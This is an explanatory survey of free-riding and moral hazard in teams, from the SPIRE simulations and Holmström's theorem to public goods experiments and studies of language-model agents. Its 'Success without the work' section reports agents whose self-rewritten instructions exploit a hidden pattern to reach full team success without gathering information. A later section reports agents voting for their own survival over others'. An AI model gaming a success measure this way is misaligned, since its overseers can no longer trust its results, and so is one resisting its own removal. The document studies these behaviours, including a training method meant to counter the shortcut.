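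The researchers had hoped that free-riding would not occur when outside offers were less common. *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents* (Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus, 2000) had found free-riding when offers were plentiful. But when there was only one offer for every ten tasks, responsible members, who had brownie points, earned 0.950 on SPIRE's income scale, and members without them earned 0.935, in a team where eleven-twelfths had them. Grosz and colleagues later found that they had tuned the settings in that test for plentiful offers, and that the responsible members' settings happened to suit the new conditions better. After they tuned the settings for a moderate number of offers, free-riding returned.

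The gains were small partly because the members differed so little. In the 2000 study, where some members had a *δ* of 0.8 and others 0.95, the gap in income was larger. When the less responsible members dropped tasks, their rank fell and they received worse tasks, which made outside offers more attractive and led them to drop more. The loss of brownie points no longer deterred them, because they lost few points for dropping a low-value task. However, free-riding explains only part of the gap. Members with a *δ* of 0.95 almost never left, and even a whole team of them earned less per head than a whole team with 0.8.

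### Is a small temptation harmless?

Grosz and colleagues argue that designers have little reason to pursue such small gains by making an agent less responsible when the group would lose a good deal. They recommend aiming for an approximate equilibrium, or epsilon-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than some small amount *ε* by changing its strategy. Designers would then give every agent the settings that work best when all agents share them.

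The small gain is to be expected at the settings that maximise average income. At those settings, a slight relaxation by everybody leaves the average almost unchanged. Since each member's relaxation lowers the others' income, it must raise that member's own income by about the same amount. Grosz and colleagues make the same point less formally, saying that with equal cost sharing, less responsible members should always do better against teammates with these settings.

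Charging the leaver the whole group cost was expected to stop nearly all departures, but in the 12-member version it would not have done so without a further norm. If all task and offer values are equally likely, a member would still gain by leaving in about 38 per cent of cases when a replacement is available and 6 per cent when none is.

A more serious problem is that the experiments do not show how large *ε* is. An approximate equilibrium has to hold against every alternative strategy, but Grosz and colleagues tried only one in each experiment, close to the recommended settings. A designer who wanted to exploit the team would look for the most profitable alternative. The experiments also compared the two kinds of member within the same team, rather than directly measuring what one designer would gain by switching a single agent.

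### What happens when members learn

SPIRE's members never changed their settings, so a small temptation could not lead more of them to leave their tasks. Das and colleagues tested members that adapt, using their simplified model. In it, a member leaves its task when an offer beats that task by more than a fixed cutoff. They first repeated the mixed-team experiment with cutoffs of 1 and 4.5, and members with the low cutoff earned more in every mix. In a team with 39 more responsible members, a single member that took every better offer did at least as well as one with a cutoff of 1.

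They then let members learn. A learning member tracks its earnings in the five rounds after dropping a task and in the five rounds after keeping one, and uses the difference as its cutoff. It also occasionally does the opposite of what its estimates suggest, less often as the run goes on. When only one member learned, its income was within about 0.02 of what it would have earned with the best fixed whole-number cutoff from 0 to 4.

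When all ten members learned and a better offer came up, they dropped their tasks 87 per cent of the time if they learned at a constant rate and 98 per cent of the time if their learning slowed over time. Average income was 1.98 in both cases. Ten members that always took the better offer earned 1.99, so learning had removed the entire benefit of restraint. A single learner alongside nine members with a fixed cutoff of 2 earned 2.25.

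Das and colleagues think the cause was probably noise, because ten members that are all changing form unreliable estimates. Teams of two learners did better, earning 2.14 and leaving in 69 per cent of cases. But even without noise, members of a large team that learned their own interests perfectly would leave too often, because each bears only part of the loss it causes. With the paper's settings, each departure eventually loses the leaver up to 0.5 through its own reputation and loses the whole team up to 2 through the group's. In a team of ten, the leaver's share of that 2 is only 0.2, so it loses at most 0.7 while the team as a whole loses up to 2.5. In a team of two, the leaver can lose up to 1.5.

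Starting responsibly did not keep agents to their tasks either. In another experiment, five members began learning at different times, and the last to start kept a cutoff of 2 for thousands of rounds before it began learning. By the end, each of the five was dropping its tasks in 77 to 79 per cent of cases. The advice to settle for an approximate equilibrium therefore works only if the agents' settings stay fixed. Agents that keep adjusting their settings in response to their own income may respond even to a small gain, and each agent's gain disappears once the others do the same.

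Das and colleagues proposed replacing individual reputation with a fee of 2 for every departure, a one-off penalty like those in leveled commitment contracts. They expected the fee to end free-riding by making all members behave as if they had a cutoff of about 2, but they did not test it. They also pointed out that a fixed fee would keep agents from finding better solutions if conditions changed.

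### A scheduler that sees every departure

Both of SPIRE's norms depend on an accurate record of dropped tasks. Glass and Grosz call the scheduler "omniscient" because, unlike the members, it knows every member's history of dropped tasks. They used it for convenience, instead of having members negotiate over each week's tasks, and did not expect this to affect their results.

The penalties depend on the information the scheduler has, even if the division of tasks may not. In Das and colleagues' model, a member's expected loss from leaving is proportional to the chance that the group notices. If a member would leave only for an offer that beats its task by 8 when the group notices every departure, it would leave for one that beats it by 4 when the group notices only half of them.

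*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a similar norm for language-model agents. Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1 that affects its chance of receiving later tasks. The reputation is a running average of the agent's performance that gives older results gradually less weight, much like SPIRE's halving of old scores. Unlike SPIRE's scores, it covers the quality of the work as well as whether the agent did it. But the quality scores come from automated measures or from whoever issued the task, so an agent can raise its reputation by scoring well on the measure even if it does the task badly.

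### Members that can refuse to help

One earlier study seems to contradict the free-riding result. In *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, Hogg and Jennings (2001) simulated six fire chiefs, each of whom protected one region of a park with up to three bulldozers and could ask to borrow bulldozers from the others. Selfish chiefs asked for bulldozers but never lent any, selfless chiefs lent whenever they could but never asked, and balanced chiefs gave equal weight to their own losses and everyone else's. When all six chiefs were of the same type, groups of balanced chiefs lost the least land in total.

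Hogg and Jennings then made a quarter, half or three-quarters of the chiefs selfish. As the number of selfish chiefs grew, balanced and selfless chiefs both did worse, but the balanced ones declined less. Grosz and colleagues take this to show that moderately social agents do better in the presence of selfish ones, which they contrast with their own result. Hogg and Jennings claim only that balanced chiefs withstand selfish ones better than selfless chiefs do, not that balanced chiefs outperform the selfish ones.

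The balanced chiefs gained their advantage by refusing to lend a bulldozer when they needed it more themselves. In SPIRE, a responsible member bears its share of the group cost every time another member leaves, and it cannot refuse.

This may also explain why learning helped the fire chiefs. In a further experiment, chiefs who learned from earlier replies which others were worth asking lost less land than chiefs who did not learn. A single learner surrounded by selfish chiefs gained little, since none of them would lend to it. Sen, whose work Grosz and colleagues review, similarly found that responsible agents can do better in the long run if they consider a partner's past behaviour before cooperating. The learners in Das and colleagues' model could not choose their partners and could decide only how readily to leave.

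## Why do members hold back effort that nobody sees?

SPIRE's scheduler had a complete record of dropped tasks, but careless work, such as failing to check a backup, leaves none. If teammates see only the team's overall results, a careless member keeps all the time it saves and bears only part of the harm. Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams. It can arise without an outside offer whenever effort is burdensome to a member and the others cannot observe it.

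### Hiring somebody to watch

Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, gave the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. The total weight they load in a day does not show how hard each man lifted, so each can work a little less hard at the other's expense. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was a monitor who watches the members, pays them and can replace them. The monitor keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else, and so has a reason to watch closely. They argued that this arrangement explains why firms exist.

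VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that, in the ideal case, a monitor knows exactly who did what, and can pay each worker just enough for the right amount of effort and keep the rest as profit. Real monitors know less. Alchian and Demsetz noted that dock workers loading a truck are easier to supervise than a lawyer preparing a case, because watching a lawyer reveals little about the quality of the thinking. Checking a teammate's plan is more like the lawyer's work, so it is also hard to supervise.

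### Why sharing the output is not enough

The economist Bengt Holmström asked in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) whether a team could do without a monitor if it divided its output in the right way. Suppose two members supply efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂, the team's output is *e*₁ + *e*₂, and an effort of *e* costs a member *e*²/2. The surplus, which is the output minus both members' costs, is highest when each supplies an effort of 1. The output is then 2, the total cost is 1, and the surplus is 1.

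If the members split the output equally, each receives only half of what its extra effort produces. Each stops at an effort of 0.5, because any more would cost it more than it gets back. Output falls to 1, costs fall to 0.25, and the surplus is 0.75. An unequal split is worse, because the member with the smaller share cuts its effort further. With shares of 80 and 20 per cent, the surplus is 0.66.

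The loss grows quickly with the size of the team:

| Members | Effort of each under equal shares | Surplus | Highest possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 |

Holmström proved that no other way of dividing the output solves the problem. A sharing rule sets each member's pay for every possible level of output. It may include bonuses, fines and sudden jumps in pay, but total pay must always equal the team's output. Under any such rule, the efficient efforts are not a Nash equilibrium, so at least one member would gain by changing its effort. The theorem assumes that members want only more pay and less effort, and that output rises smoothly with each member's effort, without increasing returns.

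To see how the proof works in the example, suppose that some sharing rule did keep both members at an effort of 1. Either member could cut its effort to 0.9, which would lower its cost from 0.5 to 0.405 and the team's output from 2 to 1.9. To deter this, the rule must cut that member's pay by at least the 0.095 it saves. But nobody can tell from an output of 1.9 who slacked, so the rule must cut both members' pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total. Since the team always pays out everything it produces, total pay falls by exactly the 0.1 of lost output, so no sharing rule can keep both members at an effort of 1.

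The same argument works for any number of members. At the efficient point, the last bit of effort costs a member exactly what it produces, so a member that reduces output by a tiny amount *ε* saves almost *ε* in effort. To deter all *n* members from doing this, total pay would have to fall by almost *nε*, but it falls only by *ε*.

If pay changes smoothly with output, each member's pay would have to rise by 1 for every extra unit of output to bring about efficient effort, but the members' total pay can rise by only 1. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes that fill gaps in Holmström's proof, warns against using this argument as a shortcut, because it does not cover rules under which pay drops suddenly when output falls short. The comparison between two levels of output covers both kinds of rule. Fines do not help, because under a balanced budget one member's fine is another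 member's income, so somebody gains from the shortfall.

### Giving an outsider the difference

The theorem no longer applies if the team doesn't have to share out everything it produces. In the example, the members could agree that each receives 1 if output reaches 2, and that otherwise an outsider takes everything. A member whose partner supplies 1 then nets 0.5 by also supplying 1 and can't do better by slacking. In Border's version, the bonuses add up to slightly less than the full output, for example 0.9 each, so the outsider also earns something when the team reaches the target.

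This outsider has a different job from Alchian and Demsetz's monitor. VoxEU points out that shareholders who never watch anybody can still be useful, because their claim on the profits means the team doesn't have to distribute everything to its members. Social Science Space gives a venture capitalist as an example. The lecture notes *moral hazard* compare a similar scheme to debt, where the team owes creditors a fixed sum and they take the whole output if it can't pay.

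However, the scheme does not guarantee that members work. Both members doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a member who expects the other to do nothing would have to supply an effort of 2 alone, at a cost of 2, to earn a bonus of 1. In another equilibrium, one member supplies 1.4 and the other 0.6, so one member can still leave most of the work to the other.

Gradual penalties avoid this difficulty in the example. Suppose each member receives the team's output minus 1. Each gets 1 when output is 2 and 0.9 when output is 1.9, with the outsider keeping the remaining 0.1. A member bears the full loss from its own slacking, so its best effort is 1 whatever its partner does. A member who leaves openly can pay the others for exactly the harm it caused, but when the team can't tell who caused the harm, every member has to pay for all of it, and the excess must go to someone outside the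 team. The members also need enough money to cover the penalties, since each would owe 1 if output fell to zero.

A more awkward problem is that the outsider gains when the team fails. Under the bonus scheme, the outsider gets nothing if output is 2 and 1.9 if output is 1.9. It could secretly offer one member 1.2 to cut its effort to 0.9. That member would net 0.795 instead of 0.5, the outsider would keep 0.7, and the other member would have worked for nothing. An outsider therefore solves the problem only if the members can trust it not to sabotage them. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) raised this danger, and 鵜野 (2024) reviews that paper in *階層組織の失敗*.

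Members may also lose their bonuses through bad luck, since a disk can fail even if everyone worked hard. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmström's remedy does not generally produce the efficient efforts when members dislike risk. Rasmusen also described a "massacre" contract that makes use of this dislike by punishing all members but one when the result is poor. The fines can go to the member who escapes, so no money has to leave the team. Nobody knows beforehand who will escape, so a poor result means a gamble that every member wants to avoid. This contract can achieve the efficient efforts under a wider range of conditions than any other contract with a balanced budget, but it would punish many innocent members during a run of bad luck.

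One member's slacking is also harder to distinguish from chance in a large team. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, showed that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only the joint output, and found data on American workers consistent with this.

### Better use of what the team can see

A team may have information beyond its total output. In the working-paper version of *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1981) showed that comparing members with one another helps only because of the information it provides, and that competition between them has no value of its own. For example, if two agents use the same server, comparing them can help to distinguish low effort from a slow server.

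Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, studied bonuses in teams where one member's effort can make another's more productive. They found that the strength of a member's incentives should be proportional both to what its own extra effort adds and to how closely its work complements that of productive colleagues. An agent that tests code may therefore deserve a large bonus if its tests make several good programmers more effective, even if the tests alone produce little.

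Working together repeatedly can help too, but these remedies become harder to use when members also have private information. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) uses the example of professional cycling, where riders know more than their teammates about their own fitness on a given day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that the team had worked for an unwell leader on a day when Cavendish was strong, a mistake that more effort from the others would not have corrected.

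### A game for language models

A language-model agent's effort consists of computing time and tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Checking a claim or inspecting a plan uses both, but often benefits another agent. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Dane Malenfant turned this situation into the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game.

In the basic version, each of two agents has a case with four options, whose values it can see. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In Malenfant's example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2. The option worth 13 is unsafe, so the right choice is the one worth 8. Play then goes as follows:

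1. Each agent either answers an easy question, which earns it 0.35, or makes a query, which costs 0.10 and reveals the unsafe option in the other agent's case. It can't do both.
2. An agent that made a query can post an anonymous warning that both agents can read.
3. Each agent chooses an option in its own case. It earns 0.15 for the best safe option, and both agents earn a further 0.50 if both choose correctly.

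If agents always pass on what they learn, and choose correctly only when warned, the payoffs depend on who queries:

| | Query costs 0.10 | Query costs 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent, if both query | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Each agent, if neither queries | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| An agent that leaves the querying to its partner | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| An agent that queries alone | −0.10 | −0.20 |

At a cost of 0.10, querying is an agent's best choice only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its partner will query too. The two therefore face a coordination problem, not a social dilemma. At costs between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

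OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol kept querying at costs well above the point where a self-interested agent would stop. It queried 99 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15, 78 per cent at 0.20, 70 per cent at 0.30 and only 4 per cent at 0.40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell more gradually, from 87 per cent at 0.15 to 46 per cent at 0.30 and 13 per cent at 0.40.

Among the other models, poor results did not always mean low effort. At the standard cost of 0.10, the small model Gemma-2-2B queried 78 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of its agents received a correct warning and acted on it. Its teams never succeeded, while agents choosing valid moves at random succeeded about 12 per cent of the time. Training on scripted examples raised Qwen3-0.6B's query rate from 0.4 to 74.5 per cent, but its teams succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. A team that looked only at final results could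 mistake such members for free-riders, although some agents in other tests do withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it.

Larger teams made cooperation harder because every member must choose correctly for the team to succeed. In a team of ten, an agent would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of each of the others for querying to be worthwhile. This differs from the reason in Holmström's theorem because each agent's reward is not diluted: success pays it 0.50 whatever the size of the team. Opus queried 90 per cent of the time in pairs and 15 per cent of the time in teams of ten. Sol still queried 96 per cent of the time in teams of ten, but the whole team succeeded in only 69 per cent of games, about what one would expect if each agent independently had a 4 per cent chance of failing.

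### Who helps at a private loss?

In the full game, an agent may refuse to query because it doubts its partner. Malenfant removed this doubt by replacing the partner with a script that always did its part, so that the team succeeded if and only if the tested model queried. The experiment then varied the query cost *k* and the model's share *α* of a team reward worth 1 in total. Querying brings the model *α* − *k*, while answering the easy question brings it 0.35, so querying pays when

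*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

For example, if a query costs 0.10, a model with a 40 per cent share gets 0.30 by querying and 0.35 by answering the question. This is the simplest form of Holmström's conflict, because querying lowers the model's payoff by 0.05 but raises the total for both agents by 0.70, including the 0.15 that the partner earns for choosing correctly.

Each of five models made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs and a range of shares. In 1,395 of these decisions, querying would have lowered the model's own payoff. Malenfant compared the point where a model's query rate crossed 50 per cent with the predicted boundary. Separate questions tested whether the models understood which action gave them the higher payoff.

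| Model | Average distance from predicted boundary | Queried at a private loss | Queried at a private gain | Understood the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No crossing | 70.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | No crossing | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

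Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts for self-interested members. Fable understood the payoffs just as well but nearly always helped. Understanding an incentive, acting on it and being willing to help are therefore separate properties. A test of payoff arithmetic would not have distinguished these models. A model that follows its assigned private objective more faithfully can also be a worse teammate.

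The small average distance for Opus is misleading on its own. Just below the boundary, where helping meant a private loss of 0.05, Opus queried only 15 per cent of the time. Its rate over all loss-making decisions was 46 per cent because it queried more often when the private loss was larger. A team could not predict this behaviour from the location of the boundary.

The models' written explanations fit their choices. Sol compared the two payoffs and chose the larger. Fable typically acknowledged that answering the question had the larger payoff, but refused to accept an unsafe outcome for a small private gain. These explanations don't prove what caused the choices. The prompt had also asked for a line that included a check on safety or format, which may have encouraged some models to put safety first. They might be less willing to do dull work that nobody describes as a safety matter.

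Helping a scripted partner also did not predict behaviour in the full game. At a query cost of 0.10, Fable queried in only 27 per cent of cases when paired with a copy of itself, and its teams never succeeded. Sol, which never helped the scripted partner at a private loss, had the most successful teams. Willingness to make sacrifices is not enough in the full game, because an agent must also anticipate what its partner will do and complete every later step.

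### Success without the work

Malenfant next tried to improve the teams with GEPA, a method in which a model rewrites its instructions after reviewing the records and scores of its own games. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, even though its agents almost stopped gathering information for each other. Their query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent.

Malenfant had deliberately made the most valuable option unsafe in every case, without telling the agents. In three separate runs, Muse's rewritten instructions came to include the same rule, which exploits this pattern by avoiding the most valuable option and taking the next best. Two agents that follow this rule and also answer their easy questions correctly can earn 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 each if both query. The rule is therefore a better strategy under the score that the method was used to raise.

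The strategy failed when the pattern changed. When Malenfant kept the new instructions but made an option's safety independent of its value, Muse's success fell to 12.5 per cent. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, success fell to zero. The agents still avoided the unsafe option in that version, but they chose the second-best option even though the best was safe. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89 and 100 per cent of the time in the two changed versions, so the games had not become too hard.

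GEPA produced three sets of instructions for Opus, all of which reached 100 per cent success in the original game. One set made the agents query every time, and it continued to succeed in both changed versions. The other two relied on the pattern and, like Muse, fell to 12.5 per cent in the first changed version and zero in the second. All three teams would have earned Holmström's full bonus for success in the original game, so even a perfect record of team success does not prove that members did their part.

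### Rewarding work that makes a difference

Malenfant proposed a training method called CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer) to keep agents from using such a shortcut instead of doing the work. It creates four versions of each game that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based only on the visible values can solve all four.

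CREDIT then replays each version with and without an agent's query. The query earns credit only if the agent makes it in all four versions and it improves the total score in each, after subtracting its cost and the reward the agent gave up. The method also trains the decision to query, the wording of the warning and the use of a warning, first separately and then together.

With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried every time, passed on the information and succeeded in all three versions of the game. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B succeeded in the original game 42 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent under GEPA. It queried 99 per cent of the time, and its remaining failures were mostly in passing on and using the information.

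The credit for useful queries may not have produced these results, at least for Opus. A query earns credit only if it helps in every version of the game, but an agent without a warning sometimes guesses correctly, and the query is then wasted in that version. As a result, all three sets of instructions for Opus received zero credit in the final checks. They passed because they met the method's other requirements, including querying and using the information correctly.

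The trained agents also kept querying when they didn't need to. When the least valuable option was always unsafe, an agent could just choose the most valuable one, but Opus still queried every time, and none of those queries improved the result. A team that rewards only success can end up with no checks at all, but rewarding visible diligence can lead members to run checks that help nobody.

CREDIT avoids some of these errors during training because the trainer knows the hidden facts, can replay a game with one action changed, and controls every agent's instructions. A working team whose members have different owners usually has none of these advantages.

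## Who punishes when the team has no central authority?

SPIRE's norms depended on a central scheduler that recorded every dropped task and set each member's work or pay. Many teams have no such scheduler. In *Tasks for agent-based negotiation teams*, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues object to Grosz and colleagues' approach because a negotiation team would struggle to apply social norms without a central authority. Creating an authority may also be difficult. They consider a trusted mediator who would combine everyone's preferences, but members may not want to reveal their full preferences, and an opportunistic member could exaggerate its own.

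Without an authority, the members have to make misconduct unprofitable. Economists study how they might do this with a simple game. Four members each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every member, so it produces 1.6 for the group but only 0.4 for its contributor.

| | Each member who contributes 20 | Each member who contributes nothing |
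|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | – |
| Three contribute | 24 | 44 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

### The threat of a breakdown

If the same four members keep playing, they can sustain contributions by threatening to stop. Each contributes everything until somebody defects, and nothing from then on. A defector gets 44 instead of 32 in the round it defects, a gain of 12, but 20 instead of 32 in every later round, a loss of 12 each time. If *δ* is the weight a member gives to the next round, the later losses are worth 12*δ*/(1 − *δ*) to it now. They at least cancel the gain when *δ* is 0.5 or more, so the threat deters any member patient enough.

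The threat fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nothing deters defection in that round, so members have no future cooperation to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. If *δ* instead stands for the chance of another round, no round is known to be the last and the threat can work.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the single-round game can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if another round is likely enough. But everybody defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

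This method needs little information. A member that contributed 20 tokens and received only 24 knows that 20 are missing and can carry out the threat without knowing who kept them. In a real team, returns may be too irregular for this calculation, so members might have to rely on a log that contains errors.

Suppose the log has a 5 per cent chance of missing each member's contribution in each round. The chance of at least one false alarm in any round is then 19 per cent, and cooperation ends for good after five or six rounds on average. If *δ* is 0.9, each member gains 120 tokens more from perfect cooperation than from general defection, but only 45 more when false alarms can end cooperation.

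The members can recover much of this loss by forgiving. If they stop contributing for two rounds after each alarm and then start again, cooperation is worth 91 more than general defection. In this example, two rounds is the shortest punishment that deters defection.

The threat also weakens when defections go unnoticed, as it does in Das and colleagues' model. If the others notice only half of all defections, *δ* has to be at least 0.67 instead of 0.5, and if they notice a quarter, at least 0.8.

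A breakdown also hurts the loyal members. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, point out that players in this game can only punish free-riders by no longer contributing, so a few selfish players may end cooperation in the whole group. They cite a review of 12 earlier experiments in which average contributions started at 40 to 60 per cent of the tokens. By the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to people who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others.

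### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter tested what happens when members can punish a particular person. Their 112 students played the four-person game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, members saw each person's contribution and could then give each of the others up to ten points. Each point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30.

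The students knew when the game would end. If they had all been rational and selfish, and had known this about one another, nobody would have punished and so nobody would have contributed. Their actual contributions, out of 20 tokens, were very different:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout: average | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout: final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
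| New group each round: average | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round: final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the final round, 82.5 per cent of the students in lasting groups contributed everything when punishment was possible, while 53 per cent contributed nothing when it was not. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available, which suggests that the threat alone had an effect. In lasting groups, students who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and so lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round.

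A lone defector earns 44 tokens, and three punishment points would reduce that to 30.8, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. The other three members could give one point each for 1 token, or one of them could give all three points for 4. If the defector then starts contributing again, each of the three gains 8 tokens per round, which is more than the punishment cost. But each would do even better if somebody else paid for it. Economists call it second-order free-riding when a member contributes to the pot but leaves the punishing to others.

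The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment often paid to punish free-riders anyway, even when groups changed every round and they could not expect to benefit from an offender's better behaviour. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. A designer can't count on an ordinary program to get angry, and so would have to give it another reason to punish.

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave the group worse off, because it takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished and gives them to nobody. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, report on 7,100 participants in 360 versions of the game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent. The versions differed in 14 respects, some of which interacted.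 For example, how much a longer game improved the results of punishment depended on whether the members could communicate.

### When members punish the contributors

People can also punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds. Each punishment point cost 1 token and took 3 from the recipient. In some cities, students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had just as harshly as they punished free-riders.

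Average contributions with punishment ranged from 29 per cent of the tokens in one city to 90 per cent in another. Contributions were lower where this antisocial punishment was more common. In those cities, low contributors also responded less to punishment, perhaps because contributing more would not have protected them.

Revenge was one likely cause of antisocial punishment. Students who were punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to punish benefits a group only if strong norms of cooperation support it.

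A free-riding program could retaliate without feeling vengeful. An owner who expects retaliation to discourage future punishment has enough reason to build it in. Hiding the punishers' identities, as in this experiment, protects them only partly if the free-rider can guess who they are.

### Expelling a member

Expelling a defector can harm loyal members less than punishing it. In the four-person game, three loyal members earn 24 each whether a persistent defector stays or goes, so they lose nothing by expelling it, while the defector's income falls from 44 to 20. The threat of expulsion deters members at the same *δ* of 0.5 as the threat of a breakdown, but after an expulsion the loyal members can carry on cooperating.

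However, the members need to know who defected. If they expel a loyal member by mistake, each remaining member loses 8 in every later round, or more if the expelled member had skills that nobody else could supply.

Expulsion also reduces the problem of who bears the burden of punishing. Fehr and Gächter describe a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) in which players can ostracise anyone who fails to cooperate. Rational, selfish players can then cooperate in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma except the last, even if they know when the game will end. Ostracising a defector is in their own interest, so anger isn't needed to explain why they do it.

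Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer applied ostracism to software agents in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (2010). Agents in a network can refuse to deal with those that break a norm, and an agent that all its peers reject loses every future benefit from interacting with them. In their simulations, violations became less common when more agents enforced the norm and when they enforced it more strictly. The shape of the network also mattered. Ostracism may not protect a small team, because a member with an indispensable skill can be impossible to exclude.

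Teams of language models may have to vote on removing a member. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studied such votes among agents that shared a lake's resources, where the reason for removal was scarcity, not misconduct. In seven of the eight models, agents favoured their own survival over another agent's. When the ballot had no added note, they accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time when resources were abundant, 8 per cent under duress and 34 per cent when the shortage was fatal.

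Notes telling the agents what to want changed their votes on removing another agent, but notes explaining that the rules allowed exile, or that the removed agent would leave unharmed, had little effect. An owner may therefore be able to influence its agent's votes through instructions. A rule that requires the consent of the member facing removal would rarely remove anyone.

### Reputation and gossip

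When partners change, team members need to know how a new partner treated others. Tewolde and colleagues tested how much records of this behaviour help language models. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to maximise their own points. In the scaled payoffs below, 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation.

| What players could rely on | Average scaled payoff |
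|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a single round | 0.07 |
| The same partners, with a record of the last three rounds | 0.59 |
| New partners each round, with their own records | 0.32 |
| New partners each round, with their own records and those of their earlier partners | 0.23 |

The models did worse with the fuller records, although in theory these should have helped. Suppose a player refuses to cooperate with a known free-rider. A new partner who sees only that player's record can't tell whether it defected to punish somebody or to free-ride. The earlier partner's record would explain the defection.

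When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. Agents therefore had a reason to avoid a bad record but little reason to build a good one. Publishing a log of past conduct may not be enough if team members do not know how to use it.

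Gossip can carry more context than a log. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language-model agents write open-ended messages about one another instead of keeping numerical scores. An earlier system, RepuNet, combined gossip with explicit scores but started with some altruistic agents. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises the newer result as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation if each agent reads the others' messages before deciding how to act, though this relies on social reasoning the models learned in training. A team would also have to consider false gossip, since a member with private goals may gain by damaging a rival's reputation.

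### Learning whom to punish

The members may not agree at first on what counts as misconduct. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues built agents that learn this from one another's punishments. Whenever one agent has a chance to punish another, all the agents can see the situation and whether the agent punished the other. Each agent uses these examples to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour.

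The agent then receives an internal bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish. It receives a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, for punishing anything else. The bonus, like the anger of Fehr and Gächter's students, makes punishing worthwhile even when the agent gains nothing else from it.

In one test, agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster when it made up a larger share of the berries, so the group did best by concentrating on one colour. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent's colour showed what it had last planted, while grey usually marked a free-rider. Agents could punish others by zapping them, which froze the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removed the target for 25 steps and took away 10 points.

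Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier concentrated more on a single colour and earned more than groups of ordinary learning agents, even after the losses from punishment. Both kinds of group zapped about equally often, so the improvement came from how the groups with the classifier used zapping. These groups also earned higher total rewards in a second test, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution.

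Some groups, however, settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Agents in these groups happened to plant blue early on, and their classifiers learned to label it as approved. A group can thus enforce a norm effectively even when every member would be better off with a different one.

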